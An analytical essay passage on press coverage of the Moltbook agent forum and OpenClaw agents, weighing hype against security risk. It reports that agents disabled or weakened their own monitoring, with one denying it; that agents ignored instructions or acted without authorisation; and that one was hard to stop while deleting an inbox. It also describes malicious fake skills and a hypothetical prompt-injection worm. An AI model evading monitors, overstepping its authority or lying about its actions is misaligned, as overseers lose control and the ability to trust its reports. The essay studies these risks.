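The security hole was real, and researchers told Nolan that the strange conversations distracted from it. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, called the spectacle "mostly performative" but thought the site was a live demonstration of everything his field had warned about. If 770,000 "toy agents" could cause this much chaos, he asked, what would happen once such systems handled company infrastructure or payments? Nolan also reports that criminals had uploaded 14 fake skills to OpenClaw's library within days. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected the computers of people who installed them, and one reached the library's front page.

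The best-known warning of this kind is Simon Willison's, and it is often distorted. Nolan reports that Willison described Moltbook as his pick for "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". In the original post, Willison says this about "this class of software", meaning OpenClaw and programs like it, and then moves on to how much fun Moltbook is. So the danger would remain even if Moltbook closed, because it comes from giving an agent private data and letting it read text from strangers and send messages, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

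He had explained the space shuttle comparison in his predictions of 8 January. He said that many people, including himself, let coding agents do almost anything on their computers, and that each time his computer survived, he told himself it was fine. The worst outcome he could imagine was a worm, a hidden instruction that takes over an agent and makes it plant copies of the instruction in software that other people will download.

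Willison also admits that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months "and every six months it doesn't happen". These failed predictions weaken his case, but less than they seem to. If getting away with risks makes people careless, he would expect a long quiet spell before a disaster, though he would also see one if no disaster were ever coming. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust his timing, but the fake skills are better evidence of whether the weakness exists.

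The alarm may not have hidden the security risks. The headlines did little to help, but many of the articles under them covered security at length. Live Science ended with it, the Associated Press gave it a section, and Fortune published Nolan's piece and Kahn's on the same day. The Cascade Institute article criticizes sensationalism for obscuring the "more prosaic" risks, yet it appeared in a national newspaper because of Moltbook. Few general readers would have come across the phrase "prompt injection" that week without the sensational coverage.

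Coverage that made agents look uncannily powerful may well have led more people to install software they couldn't secure, a harm the critics could have emphasized more. Quartz reports that Mac Minis became hard to find as people rushed to set up OpenClaw, though Steinberger said he hadn't built it for non-developers. One security researcher uploaded a fake tool to OpenClaw's library as a test, and developers from seven countries installed it.

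### Role-play by agents that have tools

Kahn argues that the agents were only imitating people, but adds that this might not matter. Because OpenClaw agents have tools, the difference between mimicking a plot and actually plotting "may become somewhat moot". Kahn contrasts them with the bots in a 2021 Facebook project, which imitated users to show how people might react to changes in the social network's recommendations. Those bots were confined to a simulated copy of the network.

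Kantrowitz (2026) devotes an essay, *MoltBook Is A Warning*, to this point, conceding in the subtitle that the site was "mostly roleplaying this time" and asking what happens when it isn't. Kantrowitz gives two reasons for concern beyond the tools themselves. The first is that forums like Reddit tend to reward anger and shock, which is a bad influence on a system that picks up its manner from what it reads. The second is that thousands of people connected their agents to the site despite the risks, which suggests how eager they are "to give control to AI no matter the consequences".

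*Moltbook shows we won't pull the plug* (Piper, 2026) argues the claim in its title while granting that most of the posts probably weren't true ("this is also true of Reddit"). The argument has the advantage of not depending on who wrote the manifesto, because it rests on what owners did within days, which is on record.

People took a risk by connecting agents to a joke-filled forum, but the stakes looked small. That is weak evidence that they would leave an agent running once it was plainly doing damage. Summer Yue tried to stop the agent that was deleting her inbox and had difficulty doing so, which is a reason to build better off switches.

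Willison is the clearest example of someone who dismissed most of the posts but took the agents seriously. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, he repeats what he told the New York Times about the posts: "Most of it is complete slop." When the reporter, Cade Metz, asked him to check a statement that the bots' science-fiction talk had "intrigued" him, he suggested "entertained" instead, because he had seen this kind of thing before. He also told the Times that agents had become significantly more powerful over the past few months and that people really wanted such assistants.

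His evidence was a different sort of post, from a forum for useful discoveries. In it, an agent described how its owner had installed a skill that let it control his Android phone remotely. The agent had woken the phone, opened Google Maps and scrolled through TikTok, and its post linked to a setup guide. Readers can try the guide themselves, so it hardly matters who wrote the post. Because the owner had asked for all of this, the example shows what agents could do but not what they wanted, a modest claim that has held up better than the manifesto or the jokes about it.

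### The agents that misbehaved later

Stronger evidence about misbehaving agents came from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by 16 October the company had disclosed 19 cases in which its models ignored instructions or acted without authorisation, most of them in May or June. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports that later that month the company described two cases in which agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, and that one of the agents then denied it.

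These cases are strong evidence against the claim, made in February, that agents do only what people tell them to. They also bear out the general concern that Kahn, Kantrowitz and others had about agents with tools. They give much less support to the headlines about a machine uprising. OpenAI was describing actions, and it had the models' written reasoning and knew what tasks people had set. The agents it describes were mostly too persistent in pursuing those tasks. OpenAI suggests that the weakened monitoring may have been "benign" over-persistence, though it says it has no satisfying explanation yet. Neither report mentions a shared plan against people.

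The likely cause is also different. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's automated graders sometimes failed to detect cheating during training and rewarded it, which made further cheating more likely. This is a failure of reinforcement learning, much like the one that occurred on a tiny scale with the books, hats and balls. Kahn had expected trouble from roughly this source, which has little to do with bots repeating science fiction.

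The earliest of the 19 cases dates from January, the month Moltbook opened. People who worried that week about agents exceeding their instructions were therefore right, but they could not have learned of the problem from a post by an account named "evil".
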